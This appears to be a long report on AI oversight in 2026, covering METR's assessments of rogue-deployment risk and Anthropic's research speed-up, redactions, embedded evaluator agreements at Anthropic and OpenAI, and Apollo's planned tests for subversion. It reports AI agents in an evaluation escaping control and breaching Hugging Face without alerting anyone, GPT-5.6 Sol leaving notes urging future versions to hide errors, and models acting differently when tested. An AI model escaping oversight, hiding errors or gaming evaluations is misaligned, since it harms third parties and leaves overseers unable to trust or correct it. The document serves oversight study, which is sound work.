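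Outsiders can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell how much the edits softened the report. The published version still contains plenty that reflects badly on OpenAI's models, including the finding that no agent alerted a human. Changes of tone and emphasis shouldn't affect the counts or the order of events, but they could affect how serious the incident sounds, so readers have more reason to be cautious about that.

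### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
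- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The breach fits none of these. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far from catastrophic.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes a fourth kind of reportable incident, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. This is closer to what happened, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach did not trigger the duty to report, because the law concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time.

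This exclusion makes sense for tests meant to provoke an escape, because a developer would otherwise have to report every success. ExploitGym was meant to measure attacks on assigned software, but the agents harmed a real company that had no part in the test. If the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke evasion, it might not apply here, although OpenAI could still argue that the breach did not demonstrate a catastrophic risk.

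The public learned of the breach anyway because Hugging Face disclosed it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have disclosed the earlier takeover of its software store, which staff discovered on July 5. Even if SB 53 had covered that takeover, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

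## Two METR reports from inside the companies

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR examined a single past incident. METR also assesses companies' day-to-day use of their own AI, including unreleased models, and published two such assessments in 2026. The Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covers the risk that AI agents inside four companies escape human control. A report published on November 5 covers how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions in both reports, but Anthropic removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

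METR opens these reports with a redaction statement, a short notice of whether a company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. The company decides what to remove, and METR writes the notice. Without it, readers couldn't tell a complete report from one with large gaps. But readers can't check METR's judgement of which gaps are important.

### Four companies in one month

METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it wanted to do an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot for that assessment. It covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

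Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which non-public details could be disclosed, METR wrote the public report.

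The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. A month later, METR accepted worse terms for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve.

METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a launch. This avoids a weakness of the GPT-5 tests, which came too late to catch dangers inside the company.

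### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation:

- **Means:** which harmful actions the agents are capable of
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards

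An agent poses much risk of this kind only if it is capable, tries to escape and can get past the monitoring. METR drew on its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, system cards and other published research. It also used results from an exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records that such exercises found new weaknesses in how companies monitor their agents.

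METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends on the agents' lack of ability. METR expected the agents to improve enough within months to substantially increase the plausible robustness of rogue deployments. The Hugging Face breach followed in July. OpenAI itself had launched the agents involved, so they don't fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but the breach makes it easier to believe that agents could do a lot without anyone at the company understanding it.

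### What the May redaction statement covers

According to the redaction statement, none of the companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR acknowledged that it flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the report doesn't mark where.

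Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. If the companies with the most worrying findings were the most likely to leave, the published findings would be too favourable. The four that stayed include three of the best-known developers, so the report still covers much of the industry.

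The companies could ask METR to anonymise details about them, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. So an insurer can learn from the report that the problem exists at leading companies, but not which of them has it worst. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. Its wish to keep good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions.

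These omissions are more likely to make the report understate the danger than exaggerate it. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore fairly strong evidence, since METR published it despite having reasons to soften its conclusions. The finding that the agents could not make these deployments highly robust is weaker evidence, because a company might have preferred to remove evidence against it.

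### One review in two versions

METR also reviews Anthropic's own risk reports. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR published two versions of this review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated version covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

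In the original, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that the report did not consider that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it.

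METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence, since a company could keep such a success secret.

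Someone who read only a corrected risk report would not know that the first version had a counting error or relied on a poor survey. With both reviews, the reader can see which problems Anthropic addressed after an outsider objected, and an appendix in each lists their differences. METR recommends the original review, which also gives some idea of how much to trust risk reports that no outsider has reviewed, because it shows how good the report's argument was before anyone corrected it.

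METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that METR saw but readers still can't, including an internal review of Anthropic's report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, and five passages missing from the public version.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring AI development inside the company.

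In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

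The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have thought the factor was 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not see this between August and November.

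### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined the question itself from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staffing was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied records of benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in the subject met with METR often and did some of the analysis.

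METR described the access as unprecedented, but it had limits. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from Anthropic's scores. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, but it disclosed the change. Under the terms of the May pilot, a company could have withdrawn from the whole exercise without readers learning of it.

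As usual, METR took no payment but used the company's models for free. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Report on research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Period | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | August 12 to October 29, 2026 |
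| Unreleased models | METR could test them | METR saw scores only |
| Who could redact | Each company, for its own non-public information | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
| Redaction statement | Nothing else important removed, except where noted | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
| Main conclusion | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

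### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's best-documented measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

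Three unreleased models had a large effect on METR's estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to these models. They make it more likely that Anthropic's pace has changed lastingly, whereas the public models alone could reflect one large jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

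The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the increase is an artefact, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Finally, the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR's other work has found that AI progress is fastest on such tasks.

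METR's overall judgement combines this measurement with evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This range is their opinion, not a confidence interval.

The judgement is more credible because the evidence moved METR's team towards a result it had not expected, though its members still disagreed among themselves. METR would have expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration difficult unless Anthropic put notably more into its research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

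### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. The argument relies heavily on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, had not caused it. Anthropic's use of computing power was growing, but no faster than before. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted so long. METR thinks that such factors played a large part in late 2025 and that the share due to AI has since grown.

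The interviews give some idea of how AI might produce the effect. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because programming a single idea could take up to two days, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, staff gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who prepares an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

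So far, AI has helped mostly by assisting researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although staff described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would slow progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

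The 80% figure is therefore much less reliable than the benchmark estimate. METR could rule out one major cause with some confidence, but its division among the remaining causes was subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that division.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers also get only a summary of the data METR could access. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR states that its descriptions cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

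Readers can thus learn what kind of evidence is missing, but not what it showed. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

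Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He stressed that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

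Not all critics rejected this argument. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. That would largely meet McCandlish's concern, because legislators could read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. A second evaluator bound to secrecy could do the same. The danger of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify showing them only to METR.

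Brinsa objects to the delay as well as the secrecy. If each model helps build the next one, a company can move on to a new generation before outsiders learn about the previous one. The August report illustrates this, since METR's correction appeared almost four months after the mid-July models it concerned.

OpenAI has shown that developers can publish at least some data on the pace of their research. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI released figures on how its pretraining had improved over time, measured by how well a model predicts text, and urged other companies to do the same. Such figures show how fast a company is improving without explaining its methods, which are what McCandlish most wanted to protect. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have released similar figures without revealing more.

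### What an outsider can still check

Anyone can test Anthropic's released models and compare their scores over time. Epoch AI publishes index scores for models from many developers. In a separate analysis of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI selects the data in four ways and fits eight kinds of curve to each selection, from steady to faster growth. Others can repeat this analysis and see how much the answer depends on the method, but they can't do that with the evidence METR had to leave out.

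Public data are much less useful for identifying the cause. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for a recent rise in scores. Anthropic might have built a much larger model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, but it could not keep increasing model size at that rate. AI might also have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, which Todd thought less likely but could not rule out.

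Anthropic's published figures on its own work allow another rough check. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, found that every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and AI may well write longer code for the same job. Like the Slack polls, his estimate concerns individual researchers, and a company's models need not improve at the same rate as its researchers' output.

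| Conclusion | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| AI agents could start small rogue deployments | Partly, through tests of public models and published incidents |
| Anthropic's public August report understated the speed-up | Partly, by comparing it with METR's account of the private version |
| Anthropic's released models improved at a given rate | Yes, with public benchmarks |
| Unreleased models continued the faster trend | Not unless Anthropic releases them |
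| Growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration | No |
| AI caused about 80% of it | No |
| No bottleneck is likely within 12 months | Only by waiting |

The best evidence of a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can run. METR did not run them either.

### Anthropic's later statements

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Anthropic soon addressed its standing against the policy in documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for faster research. In a further amendment on November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

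Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, but is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's direction.

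METR's figures are also inconclusive. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times what it was. That is just short of a doubling, but both numbers are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below 2 times. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

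The prospectus confirms that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Outsiders are even less able to check a judgement about future models than one about existing models. One advantage of the prospectus over a blog post is that a company can face legal action for false statements to investors.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's next steps. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic's own documents. It still accepts that some delay took place, because the company had told investors about one in October. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model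 in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

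## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While METR was still finishing its study of Anthropic's research pace, six of its staff began working in the company's offices under a separate arrangement. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for similar work. In September, both companies had promised evaluators a good deal of freedom, but the terms agreed later provide only part of it.

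### From the September pledges to the White House Accord

In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge that day. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this meant giving evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

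On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluators had no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled source of funding.

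The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that six companies signed in late September, includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Reuters notes that it contains nothing about how the reviews should work. Each evaluator therefore had to negotiate its own terms with a company that could choose someone else, a relationship that NPR describes as lopsided.

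### The dispute over publication

On October 13, Reuters reported that the negotiations were not going as the September pledges had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

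The companies worried that an evaluator who had watched one developer train a model could take trade secrets to a rival. The parties therefore discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if such a rule exists, it apparently applies to individuals and not to whole organisations.

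Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, while Anthropic would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and was only following its usual practice of redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose any major redactions.

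These replies do not refute much of the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text, but its communications and legal teams had needed to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Developers and evaluators already use contracts of this kind. How much this restricts evaluators depends on what counts as confidential, and information about how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

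The account relies on anonymous sources, and people in a negotiation may want it reported in a certain way. But the terms Anthropic announced two days later are consistent with the sources' claim that its position had changed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and conclusions.

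Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to Tier 2 |

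METR is in Tier 3. Its six staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

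The French technology site Clubic reported in a headline that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). That is fair for METR's conclusions, but the evidence behind them is less protected. When Anthropic explained why it couldn't publish everything, it gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and details of training were among the things it removed from METR's November report. The new terms should still be better for readers, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. They will probably help more with incidents and safety practices than with the pace of research.

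SecureBio has much weaker terms. It is a Tier 1 evaluator, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If the review is favourable, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That is a sensible way to build trust with an evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the company.

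The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. His objection is strongest against a general claim that METR has checked Anthropic, since six people may be plenty for one well-chosen question.

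Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat because nobody else can see the same records.

### OpenAI's four assessors

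OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each organisation has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training in which the model is rewarded for successful attempts. It is also due to test OpenAI's monitoring, under a preliminary agreement.
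- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internals of models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug them.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is supplementation, meaning that outsiders help with the developer's own testing.

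METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run, but within that scope METR can set its own priorities and run its own experiments. It can sample from versions of the model saved during the run and read the records of training, tests and monitoring.

### The four claims Apollo will test

Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo who will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is roughly 100 person-weeks, nearly four times as many as METR's study of Anthropic took. Apollo studies "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. For the pilot, it has narrowed the subject to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

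The assessment is built on four claims. Apollo had set them out on October 1 in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), where it argued that every developer must be able to make them confidently in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer's staff were using it.
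4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

To test the claim about training, Apollo needs to see which behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI will provide the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and some of the model's reasoning, and Apollo can question versions of the model saved during training. If a model hid a mistake and was rewarded for it, the records may show this. The concern is realistic. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

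Outsiders could come closest to checking the claim about tests without being embedded, but it is also the weakest evidence, because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. OpenAI's wording of this claim is narrower than Apollo's. OpenAI has Apollo assess whether tests "do not elicit subversion", while Apollo's October version is about whether the model has a propensity for it. A model with that propensity could still satisfy OpenAI's version if it recognised every test.

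Apollo's claim about internal use includes the word "never", so records could disprove it with one clear counterexample but could not prove it, however many were checked. The records must also be complete, and OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face breach was incomplete.

This claim also depends on the previous one. If models can plan subversion without any trace in their reasoning, finding nothing in the logs is not very reassuring. Apollo would then have to rely on what the models did, and a single harmful action can look like an ordinary mistake.

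### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning. Both will give methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is worth having, but it would be hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. A finding that embarrasses OpenAI will often also contain details of how it trains models, which it could redact for a legitimate reason. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them is a better protection. Apollo calls these rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency",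 and considers them essential to the pilot.

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing claims based only on conversations with OpenAI staff. If a researcher mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only with a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

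The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a formal attestation commits the company in a way that a remark over lunch does not. Apollo can also use what the researcher said to decide where to look. But some facts leave no record, such as a manager telling staff to ignore a warning. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

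OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, so the researcher in the example might never meet Apollo. OpenAI may withhold other information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods.

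Apollo had argued in October that verifying the four claims requires persistent, deep access. Four months of access to selected models is neither fully persistent nor unrestricted, and Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI's announcement presents the work as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and, he points out, does not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it does not specify a level of access.

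### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what embedding should involve. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed, in a personal capacity. These staff have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but they also know from experience which terms cause trouble.

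The letter has five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, and companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should have protection against retaliation, and their access should match that of the company's own senior risk assessors. The two most detailed sets of terms meet these conditions to different degrees:

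| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over conclusions | Yes, Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with unequal access | Four organisations with different subjects |
| Openness about limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can describe redactions and refused attestations |
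| Access like a senior employee's | Close, but without model architecture | No, limited to agreed claims, models, periods and staff |

The letter allows companies to withhold customers' data but makes no exception for architecture. Anthropic might answer that evaluators' access should be compared with that of its own risk assessors, so the exclusion would be a problem only if those assessors can see the architecture and need it for their work. OpenAI's selection of staff departs more clearly from the letter, because the signatories ask for candid one-on-one conversations with the relevant employees. METR also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, the day before Anthropic's announcement.

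The signatories would accept redactions made through a time-limited process that protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Apollo's agreement uses the term "confidential information", which could cover much more. A deadline also matters to anyone who uses the reports to make decisions, because a finding about a model is less useful once the company has replaced the model.

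Accenture's role most clearly conflicts with the letter, whose signatories say an embedded evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Faculty's staff may do excellent tests, but if they found something that should stop businesses from using Claude, their parent company, Accenture, would lose money by reporting it.

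Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to write into a contract. A company that promises not to sue an evaluator can still decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Apollo hopes for broader access afterwards. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood admitted to similar pressure in their write-up of the Hugging Face breach.

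### An experiment on access, data and compute

The case for embedding evaluators depends on the assumption that they do better work when they can see more. Goyal and colleagues tested part of this assumption in November 2026, asking how much an auditor gains from access to the model's internals, from data (the number of questions the auditor can ask) and from compute (the size of the auditor's own analysis tool).

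In their experiments, the researchers used a small neural network, called a "probe", in place of an auditor. It receives whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. They trained probes on many combinations of the three resources and compared the verdicts with the truth, which they knew in advance. If two combinations give equally good verdicts, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

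Access started with the model's answer alone. The next step added a numerical confidence score. The researchers then revealed the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
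| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Most useful resource | Data and compute | Access | Access, almost all from one layer |

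A classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as approve and reject. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the fairness gap is 0.15. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. These results make sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor needs only those answers, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

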